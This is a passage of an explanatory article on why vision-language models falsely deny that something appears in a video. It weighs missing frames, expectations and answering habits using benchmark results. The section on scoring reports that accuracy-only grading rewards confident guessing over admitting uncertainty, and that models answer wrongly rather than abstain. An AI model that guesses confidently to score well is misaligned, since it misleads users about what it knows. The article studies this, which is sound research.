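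POPE's photographs are closer to the umbrella case because they are unaltered and the questions concern ordinary objects. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so one can calculate the rate of false denials from the scores Ren and colleagues report. On the question set where accuracy rose from 83.3 to 87.1 percent, LLaVA-1.5 without NoLan denied about 27 percent of the objects that were present and affirmed about 6 percent of those that weren't. With the adjustable version of NoLan, false denials fell to about 17 percent and false affirmations rose to about 9 percent. With the simpler version, false denials fell to about 24 percent and false affirmations to about 3 percent.

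Reducing the text's influence removed at most about two-fifths of the false denials by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. In the remaining cases, the correction may have been too weak to overcome the expectation, or the model may not have recognised the object.

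## The third explanation: training and question format favour a flat answer

When the frames leave a model uncertain whether the clip shows a red umbrella, it still has to reply. The third explanation is that the model's training and the form of the question determine whether it answers "yes", "no" or "I can't tell".

This explanation would account for the firm tone of a denial. Missing frames don't explain that tone, and an expectation explains it only when the expectation is strong. A model trained to give flat answers would sound equally certain whether its expectation was strong or weak. The explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that three open models, given no video, rarely declined to answer until the prompt offered a way to do so.

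### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses none, a student who doesn't know the answer is better off guessing than leaving the question blank. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in the same way.

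Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − c(1 − q).

This is above zero only when q is greater than c/(1 + c), so the model should answer only when its confidence is above that value.

The table applies the rule to two cases in which a model answers "no" about the umbrella clip. In the first, the model started from a prior of 0.5 and found no umbrella in 64 evenly spaced stills, so its confidence in "no" is 61 percent. In the second, the model has received no video but assumes that one street video in twenty shows a red umbrella, so its confidence is 95 percent.

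| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for "no" when 61% sure | Expected score for "no" when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −2.90 | 0.50 |

If errors carry no penalty, a model should answer however little information it has. If an error loses 9 points, the model with 64 stills should decline to answer, but the model with no video should still say "no" if the questions are about red umbrellas in randomly chosen street videos. A penalty for errors therefore discourages blind denials only if the things asked about are present fairly often, as they are when real users ask.

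Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may rank "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a model that guesses has an advantage at every stage. Letting a model search for more information doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" when the search is inconclusive. The same would apply to a model that can load more segments of a video.

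A newer version of the argument includes experiments. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

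How often GPT-5-mini declined to answer depended heavily on the instructions. When told that only right answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5 percent of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent and its error rate to 76.7 percent. The same model now gave wrong answers to most of the questions it had previously declined.

The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four, but it also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how much credit the models would get for declining, they declined more often as the credit increased. Even so, without the safeguard and with scoring equivalent to a penalty of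 3 or 9 points per error, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

These experiments show that common scoring rules favour guessing and that models answer too often even when told the stakes. They don't show that such scoring caused the tendency. Showing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing the results.

### How often current models guess

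Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, shows how much current models differ. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the original version, had 6,000 questions in six fields, and the update removed those that had become too easy. The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or refusals:

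hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of only 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, which gave it the highest net score, 54.

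These are text questions about facts, so the rates don't apply directly to videos. A model that rarely guesses about history may still fail to account for a missing clip or for an umbrella that could have appeared between two stills. Guessing also scores better on yes-or-no questions, because a blind guess is right half of the time on a balanced test, whereas a blind guess at a date is almost always wrong.

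### From too many "yes" answers to more "no" answers

The scoring argument can explain why an unsure model answers at all, but not why it says "no". On a balanced test, always saying "yes" scores as well as always saying "no". The third explanation can therefore account for false denials only if something in the model's training or in the question also pushes the model towards "no".

Several early tests, including the POPE photograph test from 2023, found that models had the opposite bias and said "yes" too often. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, cite this work and attribute the problem to training data in which the answer to most questions was "yes". This imbalance arises easily because people usually ask about things that are visible.

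The yes bias doesn't depend on the picture. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that models gave a high share of "yes" answers to POPE-style questions even when they received no image, and concludes that the bias comes from the language model. This resembles the second explanation, since in both cases the model relies on something other than the picture. But an expectation about what street videos usually contain should favour "yes" for shop windows and "no" for umbrellas, while a yes bias would favour "yes" for both.

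*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" by subtracting the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the share that the model answers "yes". The result is positive if the model says "yes" too often and negative if it says "no" too often. The paper's main experiments use LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

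Later training, such as VaPR, has moved some models towards "no". Wadhawan and colleagues took correct answers from an existing training set and had GPT-4o insert an error into each while keeping its length and style. For instance, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes". They collected 30,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers among the yes-or-no questions. They then used direct preference optimization to train LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL to prefer the correct answer in each pair.

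Before this training, the models favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test that pairs similar questions and images to catch models that rely too little on the image. Afterwards, they answered "no" more often than "yes". The shift was largest in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers attribute the shift to better perception and reasoning, and that model's NaturalBench score rose from 14.9 to 18.2. However, its POPE score rose only from 86.0 to 86.3, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.4. The training therefore did little to improve the LLaVA models' overall ability to tell whether an object is in a photograph, which is the skill the umbrella question requires.

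A model can answer "no" more often without making more false denials, because many of its earlier "yes" answers were wrong. To find out whether it has become worse at acknowledging what is there, researchers have to count both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers.

### Whether less fabrication means more denial

We can think of a model as answering "yes" when its evidence for an object passes a cut-off. Raising the cut-off prevents some fabrications, but it also makes the model deny objects for which it has only moderate evidence. Improving the evidence itself can reduce both errors.

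*CAST* (2026) reports both. It aims to reduce fabrication by using captions to steer a model's attention to the image, and tests this method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with two sets of 3,000 POPE questions. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set and are common objects in the other. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions in each set. The last column of the table below uses the measure of yes bias described earlier.

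| Question set | Version | False denials | False "yes" answers | Yes bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | Original | 140 (9.3%) | 274 (18.3%) | +4.5 |
| Common objects | With CAST | 223 (14.9%) | 120 (8.0%) | −3.4 |
| Random objects | Original | 160 (10.7%) | 197 (13.1%) | +1.2 |
| Random objects | With CAST | 210 (14.0%) | 83 (5.5%) | −4.2 |

*CAST* presents the drop in false "yes" answers as a success in reducing yes bias. But on the common objects, the method added 83 false denials while preventing 154 fabrications, and the model went from saying "yes" too often to saying "no" too often. Total errors still fell, from 414 to 343, but if a false denial does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a fabrication, the original model was better.

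This is a clear example of the trade-off, but it comes from one old model, photographs instead of videos, and a method that adjusts the model's attention instead of retraining it. The trade-off can also be reversed, as Si and colleagues found when a correction made the same model miss fewer objects but invent more. It isn't inevitable, because the simpler version of NoLan, the method that amplifies the picture's influence, slightly reduced both errors on one set of POPE questions.

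The same model can even lean in different directions in different studies, so a bias measured in one setting is a poor guide to what the model will do in another. Without correction, LLaVA-1.5 gave more false "yes" answers than false denials in *CAST*, but most of its errors in Ren and colleagues' results for NoLan were false denials. The studies may have used different photographs, prompts or ways of choosing each word of the answer.

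The evidence from 2026 is mixed as well. Most of the models that Abdullah and colleagues tested affirmed actions that never happened, while the Mistral model in the chest X-ray study answered "no" to nearly everything. Training can produce a model that denies too much, but these results don't show that current chatbots generally do.

### When none of the options is right

If models had a general habit of denial, they should readily say that none of the answers on offer is correct. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about videos. They removed the correct option from each question and left the video and the rest of the question unchanged. They then asked the question in three ways:

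- With "None of the above" added as an option.
- With no such option, but with an instruction to reply "None of the above" if nothing on the list was correct.
- With no hint that the correct answer might be missing.

The table shows results for six of the eleven models tested on Video-MME, a benchmark of four-option questions. Most models received 64 frames per video.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose "None of the above" | Wrote "None of the above" when told they could | Noticed without a hint |
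|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 64.3% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 68.1% | 23.0% | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 52.1% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

Eight of the eleven models chose "None of the above" less than 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Moving the option around the list made some difference, but not enough to explain the result. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it between 18 and 30 percent of the time, depending on where it appeared. On EgoSchema, a second set of video questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the other models, choosing the option 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for GPT-4o.

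Oddly, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote "None of the above" in 61.7 percent of its free-form answers. Wang and colleagues don't take the figure as a sign of good judgement, because in most of its responses the model also invented further turns of the conversation or repeated itself.

Not knowing the correct answer explains only part of the failure. The open models were more likely to choose "None of the above" on questions they had originally answered correctly, which suggests that they sometimes noticed the answer was gone. But the effect was small, and they usually chose a wrong option even on those questions. They were also about as confident in the wrong option as they had been in their original answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on multiple-choice questions teaches models to pick something from the list, though they didn't test this by changing a model's training. Kalai and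 colleagues describe the same kind of pressure.

With more frames, the models answered more of the original questions correctly but were less likely to identify when no option was right. Longer input alone could have caused this decline, so the researchers compared three versions of the input for Gemma3-12B.

| Input to Gemma3-12B | Chose "None of the above" | Wrote "None of the above" when told they could |
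|---|---|---|
| 8 frames | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| 8 frames, with the last repeated eight times | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| 16 different frames | 29.2% | 18.4% |

Repeating a frame made little difference, but adding new frames lowered the free-form rate by about six percentage points. The researchers infer that extra visual content gives a model more material to match with the remaining options. That is plausible, because more frames of a street video show more things that loosely fit a wrong answer. But the multiple-choice rate fell by less than two points, and this comparison covers only one model.

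These results count against a general habit of denial. The models had an explicit chance to reject every option on the list, which was always correct, but they mostly accepted a wrong answer. All of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Rejecting a list of options also differs somewhat from denying that something is in a video, although a statement denying an event can do both when it is one of the options.

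The results are easier to reconcile with a narrower version of the third explanation, in which models tend to give whatever kind of answer the question calls for. Given a list, a model picks one of the options. Asked "Is there a red umbrella?", an unsure model picks "yes" or "no". "Which way does the woman with the red umbrella walk?" calls for a direction and presupposes the umbrella. If this version is right, a model that denies the umbrella when asked the yes-or-no question should often give a direction when asked the other question about the same clip. Researchers could put both questions to a model about many clips, some with the umbrella and some without. If the model named a direction equally often for both groups of clips, then whether it acknowledged an umbrella would depend on the form of the question.

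## Whether denials stop when the model is given the relevant frames

If the umbrella user's chatbot said "no" because it never received the still from 1:12, sending that still should change the answer. If an expectation or an answering habit caused the denial, the chatbot should often say "no" even after receiving the still. Researchers have run versions of this test by sending models more frames, or exactly the relevant ones, and counting the remaining errors.

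### More frames of brief events

*Moment-Video*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, suits this test because sparse sampling easily misses its events. It has 1,000 questions, each about a different video, and half of the videos last about eight seconds or less. For a sample of 300 questions, the researchers timed the 609 events a model would need to see, and about 88 percent lasted no more than a second.

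The researchers tested 34 models. The best, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 26.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.4 percent for GPT-5.4. People who watched the videos answered 200 of the questions, and 84 percent of their 300 answers were correct.

Most of the models received one frame per second, so missing frames could explain much of the gap. To check, two annotators looked at the frames that five of the models had received for the 300 sampled questions and judged whether those frames showed enough to answer each question. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which received at most 50 frames per video.

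| Evidence in the frames | Questions at 1 fps | Correct | Questions at 8 fps | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 65 | 38.5% | 253 | 35.6% |
| Incomplete | 110 | 11.8% | 31 | 12.9% |
| Absent | 125 | 23.2% | 16 | 25.0% |
| All questions | 300 | 22.3% | 300 | 32.7% |

Increasing the frame rate from 1 to 8 frames per second raised the share of events needed to answer that were visible in the frames from 41.7 to 90.0 percent. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, so missing evidence probably caused some of its errors. But even when the frames showed enough to answer, it was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

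At 1 fps, GPT-5.4 answered 233 questions wrongly, and in 193 of those cases the evidence was incomplete or absent. At 8 fps it still answered 202 wrongly, 163 of them with sufficient evidence. When a frame is missing, it may therefore not be the only reason for the error, and the 1 fps results alone would greatly exaggerate the importance of missing frames.

The open models gained less. At 8 fps, the annotators found enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the model, but the four models answered only 21 to 32 percent of those correctly. For InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, coverage of the needed events rose from 44 to 94 percent while overall accuracy fell from 22.0 to 20.7 percent. For 43 questions, Liu and colleagues also gave three open models every frame of the video. Gemma-4-31B answered 13 correctly, Qwen3.6-27B nine and InternVL3.5 five.

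These figures may overstate how much evidence the frames gave the models. The annotators knew the reference answer when they judged the frames, which makes a faint clue easier to spot. The people who scored 84 percent watched the videos rather than the sampled stills. A fairer comparison would show people the same stills without the reference answer.

### Questions about whether something happened

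Most wrong answers on *Moment-Video* are not denials. In one video, a volleyball player hits the ball four times. Asked for the number of hits, GPT-5.4 answered two and Seed-2.0-Pro answered three, which are undercounts. MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi, answered that the player never touched the ball, which is a false denial. In another video, lightning damaged some trees, but GPT-5.4 gave strong wind as the cause and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a tornado. Both explanations of false denials could account for this mistake, since a flash of lightning can fall between two frames and wind is a likely cause of storm damage.

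The closest results to the umbrella case come from 135 "temporal occurrence" questions, which ask about the presence, absence or immediate change of something brief. People answered 81 percent of a sample of these questions correctly, and Seed-2.0-Pro answered 50 percent of the full set correctly. The effect of more frames varied widely between models.

| Model | Occurrence questions correct at 1 fps | At 8 fps |
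|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 30.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.6% | 16.3% |

Even these scores don't give a rate of false denials. Some occurrence questions ask for a description, and a model can acknowledge the event but describe it wrongly. One asks whether anything that couldn't happen in the real world appears in a video where a basketball stops bouncing and then suddenly bounces up again. MiMo-V2.5 said that nothing appeared to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro said "yes" but gave a different reason, that the ball's markings kept changing.

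Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse test by removing the frames that showed the needed events. On the 40 occurrence questions in their sample, Qwen3.6-27B went from seven right answers to two, InternVL3.5 from seven to three, and Gemma-4-31B from ten to four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the models used those frames when they had them. The test can't show how well the models recognise an absence, because the researchers kept the original reference answers, so a model that correctly noticed that the event was gone would have been marked wrong.

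### Why errors remain when the evidence is in view

Errors that persist when a model is given extra frames suggest that missing frames aren't the whole explanation, but they don't establish that expectations or answering habits caused the errors. The model may have failed to make out what a frame showed. *AlignVid* (2025), a paper on video generation, describes an error by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which its researchers used to check generated clips. Asked whether a cat was visible, the model said no, the video showed a bear. The video also showed a cat, which was smaller than the bear. Expectation could have contributed, since a person would not normally expect a cat beside a bear, but *AlignVid* attributes the error to the model's attention to the larger animal.

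*InCue* (2026), which tries to direct a model's attention to the relevant part of an image, describes three kinds of remaining failure. The encoder loses needed detail in very small targets when it turns the picture into tokens, especially when it uses few tokens. Expectations can also override the picture, as when a model answers that a fire hydrant is red because hydrants usually are. In other cases, the model's initial confidence in a wrong answer is so high that better attention brings the right answer closer but not ahead. The loss of detail is a form of missing evidence, even though a person would find enough evidence in the same frame.

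Models also have difficulty finding the event among the other frames. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to give the start and end times of the events that supported their answers. The models located all the needed events for at most 10 percent of the questions. Their accuracy was 13 to 16 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest, although events that are easy to find may also be easy to describe.

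Some evidence suggests that models lose much of what a video shows before they begin to reason about an answer. In *VIDEOP2R*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down what it observed in a video before answering. They gave those observations, without the video, to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 55.5 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.9 percent with the video itself. As in Tong and colleagues' test with written descriptions of impossible events, the model did better with words than with frames. But the training rewarded observations that supported the right answer, so the text may also have hinted at that answer.

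### Exactly the right frames

Baskar and colleagues went further and gave models the relevant frames. Their 24-second synthetic videos show up to 12 events of one kind: a ball touching a wall, an object blinking, or a display changing state. In one condition, the models received only three stills per event, taken a tenth of a second before it, as it happened, and a tenth of a second after.

| Model | Events to count | Correct with ordinary sampling | Correct with stills of each event |
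|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ball contacts | 19.6% at 1 fps, 29.3% at 4 fps | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blinks | 7.1% at 1 fps, 14.4% at 2 fps | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Changes of state | 36.8% at 1 fps, 40.7% at 4 fps | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Changes of state | 55.5–58.8% at 2 fps | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Changes of state | 26.6% at 2 fps | 69.4% |

For ball contacts and blinks, giving the models stills of the events helped far more than raising the frame rate. This is the best evidence here for the first explanation, but the comparison makes the models look better than they are, because each event had three stills and a model could find the count by dividing by three. Gemini evidently didn't just do that, since it was nearly perfect up to five contacts but almost always wrong at ten or more. Something other than access to the events must have limited it on the longer sequences.

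The same method made Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol much worse at counting changes of state. Baskar and colleagues reason that a model needs the frames between changes to keep track of the current state. That may be true of these two models, but Qwen3-VL-8B improved greatly without those frames, perhaps because it could guess the count from the number of stills.

A model given more frames can also get the total right without correctly identifying when the events happened. At 4 fps, Gemini counted the ball contacts correctly in 29.3 percent of videos, but in nearly all of those videos the times it listed matched the real contact times poorly.

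Models don't all report too few events, as they should if they had a general tendency to deny them. Baskar and colleagues divided the number of events each model listed with times by the number that occurred. The ratio was 0.68 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.21 for Qwen3-VL-235B, but 13.04 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The low ratios partly reflect how the models wrote their answers, because an event mentioned without a time didn't count.

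On the ball videos, Qwen3-VL-8B had a ratio of 28.76 when asked for a direct answer, but 0.26 when told to list the events and then check the list for missed or double-counted ones. Its accuracy rose only from 12.4 to 13.5 percent. This fits the third explanation, since the second prompt changed how much the model reported without making it much better at counting.

### Newer models

Models released since these tests still miss things even when they have plenty of frames. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on images and videos. Models that don't accept video files received up to 500 evenly spaced frames, or as many as the model allowed. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, answered 51.1 percent of the video questions correctly, compared with 36.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 34.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 91.9 percent for people. GPT-6 Astra scored only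 11.7 percent without the videos, so it was using the videos to answer.

Missing a decisive visual cue was the most common cause of failure across the models, at 21 percent. However, the benchmark's questions are about what a scene implies, such as why a man stops running after a bus. It deliberately excludes questions that could be answered by looking closely at one part of the picture. GPT-6 Astra could therefore score 51 percent on this benchmark and still be much better at noticing an umbrella. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which tested the same model on 55 vision benchmarks, reports strong results on video but larger gaps in tasks that need consistency over time or specialised fine detail.

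### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would put the same question to a model with four different inputs and use pairs of clips that differ only in the thing asked about. In one ten-second clip, a woman carries a red umbrella across the background for a second. In its twin, she crosses without it. The researchers ask "Is there a red umbrella in this video?" and supply one of the following:

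- no video
- a transcript that doesn't mention the umbrella
- a few stills from before and after the woman crosses
- closely spaced stills from the whole clip

With any of the first three inputs, the model receives the same material for both clips, so the only well-founded reply is that it can't tell. Only the full set of stills lets it distinguish the two.

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial precedent in *Not Another Text Benchmark*. They took 20 videos with a clear moment of contact, such as a kick or a throw, and made versions with and without that moment. They then showed models a still of the contact and asked whether it had been in the video. They were testing whether models would wrongly "remember" a contact that the later footage implied, but the same kind of pair can expose false denials.

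The clips without the umbrella are essential for scoring. Suppose two models each deny 40 percent of the umbrellas they are shown. The first also reports an umbrella in 2 percent of the clips without one, and the second in 50 percent. The first model can usually tell the clips apart but is reluctant to say "yes", while the second is close to guessing. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses a standard method to separate these two qualities:

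d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of "yes" answers when the thing is present, and F is the share when it is absent. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. A higher d′ means the model tells the clips apart better, and a positive c means it is biased towards "no". The first model has a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.9. The second has a d′ of about 0.25 and a c of −0.1.

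A model could lean towards "no" because the thing it is asked about is unlikely to appear in a video, or because it tends to answer "no" whatever the question. The experiment therefore also needs clips of common things, such as shop windows, for which only the second explanation predicts a lean towards "no".

| Main cause of denials | Without the relevant stills | With closely spaced stills |
|---|---|---|
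| Missing evidence | Denials of things the model didn't receive | Few denials |
| Expectation | Mostly "no" for umbrellas and "yes" for shop windows | Denials continue mainly for umbrellas |
| Habit of saying "no" | Mostly "no" for both | Denials continue for both |
| Poor recognition | No particular pattern | Denials continue mainly for small or blurred things |

To test whether the question format forces a definite answer, the researchers would run every trial twice, once with "I can't tell" as an explicit option and once without. The rest of the wording should stay the same. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of judgements about texts, found that a model's lean towards one answer depends on the prompt as well as the model.

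The researchers would also need to control which frames each model sees. This is easy with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which take only stills. Gemini should get the same stills instead of the video file, so that the comparison is fair. Five stills per second would make 50 for a ten-second clip, the most that Baskar and colleagues could send GPT-5.6 Sol in one request, and about five of them would show the umbrella. If a model denied that the umbrella was there, the researchers could send those five alone to find out whether it had failed to find the umbrella among the other frames. They could then send an enlarged crop of one to find out whether it had failed to recognise the umbrella at its original size.

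## Whether written reasoning corrects a false denial or produces one

If a chatbot wrongly denies that the video shows an umbrella, an obvious remedy is to have it write out its reasoning before it answers, as many models can. It might go through its frames in turn and find the still from 1:12 that it had overlooked, or it might write a plausible argument that there is no umbrella.

In general tests of video understanding, reasoning raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered complex questions more accurately as researchers raised its reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 3.8 points, or by 5.8 when the model also had subtitles, but lowered KimiVL-16B's by 3.3. On the altered pictures that Vo and colleagues used, counting accuracy rose to about 40 percent as the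 reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still.

These results all group denials with other errors. Weng and Huang isolated denials by offering models two answers, one of them a false denial, and measuring how often the models chose it, with and without written reasoning.

### A true statement against a denial

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *TOC-Bench*, had collected real videos, 29 seconds long on average, to test whether models can keep track of objects that get hidden, leave the picture or return. Weng and Huang took 400 of these videos. Each question refers to an event. One, for example, asks how much of some jars is visible when a cell phone first appears. For that video they had three statements:

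- **True:** when the phone first shows up, the jars are partly hidden.
- **Denial:** the phone never shows up anywhere in the video.
- **Changed detail:** when the phone first shows up, the jars are fully visible.

The model had to choose between the true statement and one of the false ones. Spotting the phone is enough to reject the denial, but rejecting the changed detail also requires looking at the jars at the right moment.

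A language model drafted the true statements, one of the researchers checked each against the full video, and fixed rules produced the false ones. Two outside annotators then judged all 1,200 statements without knowing which were meant to be true. For each kind of false statement, both annotators confirmed the labels on 383 of the 400 videos. For at least 90 percent of the statements, they also found the relevant evidence in the frames the models received.

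The main test used four open models: Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.5V, InternVL3.5-38B and Molmo2-8B. The models received 48 to 80 frames per video. For an immediate answer, the researchers had the model write nothing and compared the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" where it would normally write its choice. For a reasoned answer, they asked for a brief rationale based on the evidence and then a letter. Each pair of statements appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would score 50 percent.

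| Model | Denial: immediate | Denial: reasoned | Changed detail: immediate | Changed detail: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.62% | 43.12% | 65.50% | 64.12% |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.25% | 57.12% | 59.00% | 63.75% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.50% | 63.62% | 54.50% | 60.12% |
| Molmo2-8B | 37.50% | 32.38% | 59.38% | 53.25% |

Because the questions have only two options, nearly every wrong answer in the denial columns is a false denial. Reasoning raised Qwen's rate of false denials from about 33 to 57 percent and InternVL's from about 14 to 36 percent. Both increases remained above 20 points when Weng and Huang kept only the videos for which both annotators confirmed the label and could see the evidence in the frames given to the model. The smaller declines in accuracy for GLM and Molmo could be due to chance, as could all four changes on the questions with a changed detail.

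GLM has a built-in reasoning mode, which the researchers switched off for the main comparison. With the mode on, GLM's accuracy against denials fell to 44.12 percent, 19 points lower than when it answered immediately, while its accuracy on changed details rose to 64.50 percent. Results from brief rationales may therefore understate the effect of longer reasoning on this model.

A second set of 800 short clips, from the Vinoground benchmark, gave a similar but weaker result. Weng and Huang found that accuracy against denials fell by 4 to 10 points for all four models, with reasoning settings chosen for each one. They tested two more open models on both sets. On the TOC-Bench videos, Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy against denials fell by 4.5 points but Aria's rose by 7, so reasoning doesn't make every model more prone to denial.

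### What the models chose without a video

When the models had to answer immediately without seeing any frames, Qwen chose the true statement over the denial 8 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Molmo, 51 percent for GLM and 75 percent for InternVL.

Qwen's prompt stated that there were no frames, and Qwen had no option to abstain, so "the event does not occur" may have been the closest available answer to "I can't tell". Without the video, InternVL mostly answered that the events occurred, so much of its 86.5 percent accuracy with the video may not have come from watching it. Molmo scored almost the same with and without the video.

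The main result is hard to interpret because the denial was false in almost every pair. Both annotators judged it true for only one video, in which a sugar jar never came back into view. A model that accepted every event would therefore have scored almost 100 percent. InternVL's lower score after reasoning could reflect a weaker tendency to answer "yes" or poorer use of the frames, and the test has too few true denials to distinguish between these explanations.

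For Qwen, an earlier set of runs gives a clearer answer. The settings differed slightly, but these runs included reasoned answers without a video.

| Qwen's answer | Chose the denial without video | Chose the denial with video |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 96.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoned | 77.8% | 55.0% |

Reasoning made Qwen deny fewer events when it had no video and more when it had one, so its answers depended less on the video. The video changed its denial rate by about 60 percentage points when it answered immediately, but by only 23 when it reasoned first. A general push towards "no" would not explain this, because it would have raised the denial rate both with and without the video. The result fits the lower perception scores that Tong and colleagues found when they asked models to reason about impossible events.

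In the same runs, by contrast, InternVL without a video chose the true statement 67 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 32 percent when it reasoned first. About an eighth of the reasoned responses ran out of space before giving an answer, which counted as wrong, but that explains only part of the drop.

### What Qwen wrote before denying an event

Weng and Huang analysed Qwen's reasoning in those earlier runs, where its accuracy against denials fell from 61.38 to 43.75 percent. Qwen chose the denial in 440 of its 800 reasoned answers.

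| What the reasoning did | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concluded that the event never happened | 396 |
| Accepted the event, disputed a detail of the true statement, and chose the denial by elimination | 23 |
| Went back and forth at length, then gave a letter that contradicted its own assessment | 16 |
| Misread the denial as a claim about timing | 5 |

For this classification, a language model read 176 of the answers individually, and a rule assigned the other 264, which explicitly asserted an absence, to the largest group. The language model also checked 30 excerpts from answers with such assertions, and 29 did conclude that the event was absent.

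In some of the 396 answers, Qwen reported seeing the event before denying it. Of the 132 that the language model read individually, 31 located the event at a particular frame, then disputed some detail and concluded that it hadn't happened. Another 27 argued that the object had been in view all along. In 21, Qwen applied a strict standard, for instance that an object wasn't "fully hidden". A chatbot could likewise notice the umbrella, decide that it is closer to orange than red, and reply that no umbrella appears.

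The decline also depended on the kind of event. Qwen's accuracy fell from 73 to 33 percent on the 83 videos where something "comes back into view", but only from 59 to 56 percent on the 80 where something "gets partly hidden". An object can come back into view only if it was out of view before, so a model that misses the absence can produce reasoning that the object never returned.

### The wooden cabinet and the bottle

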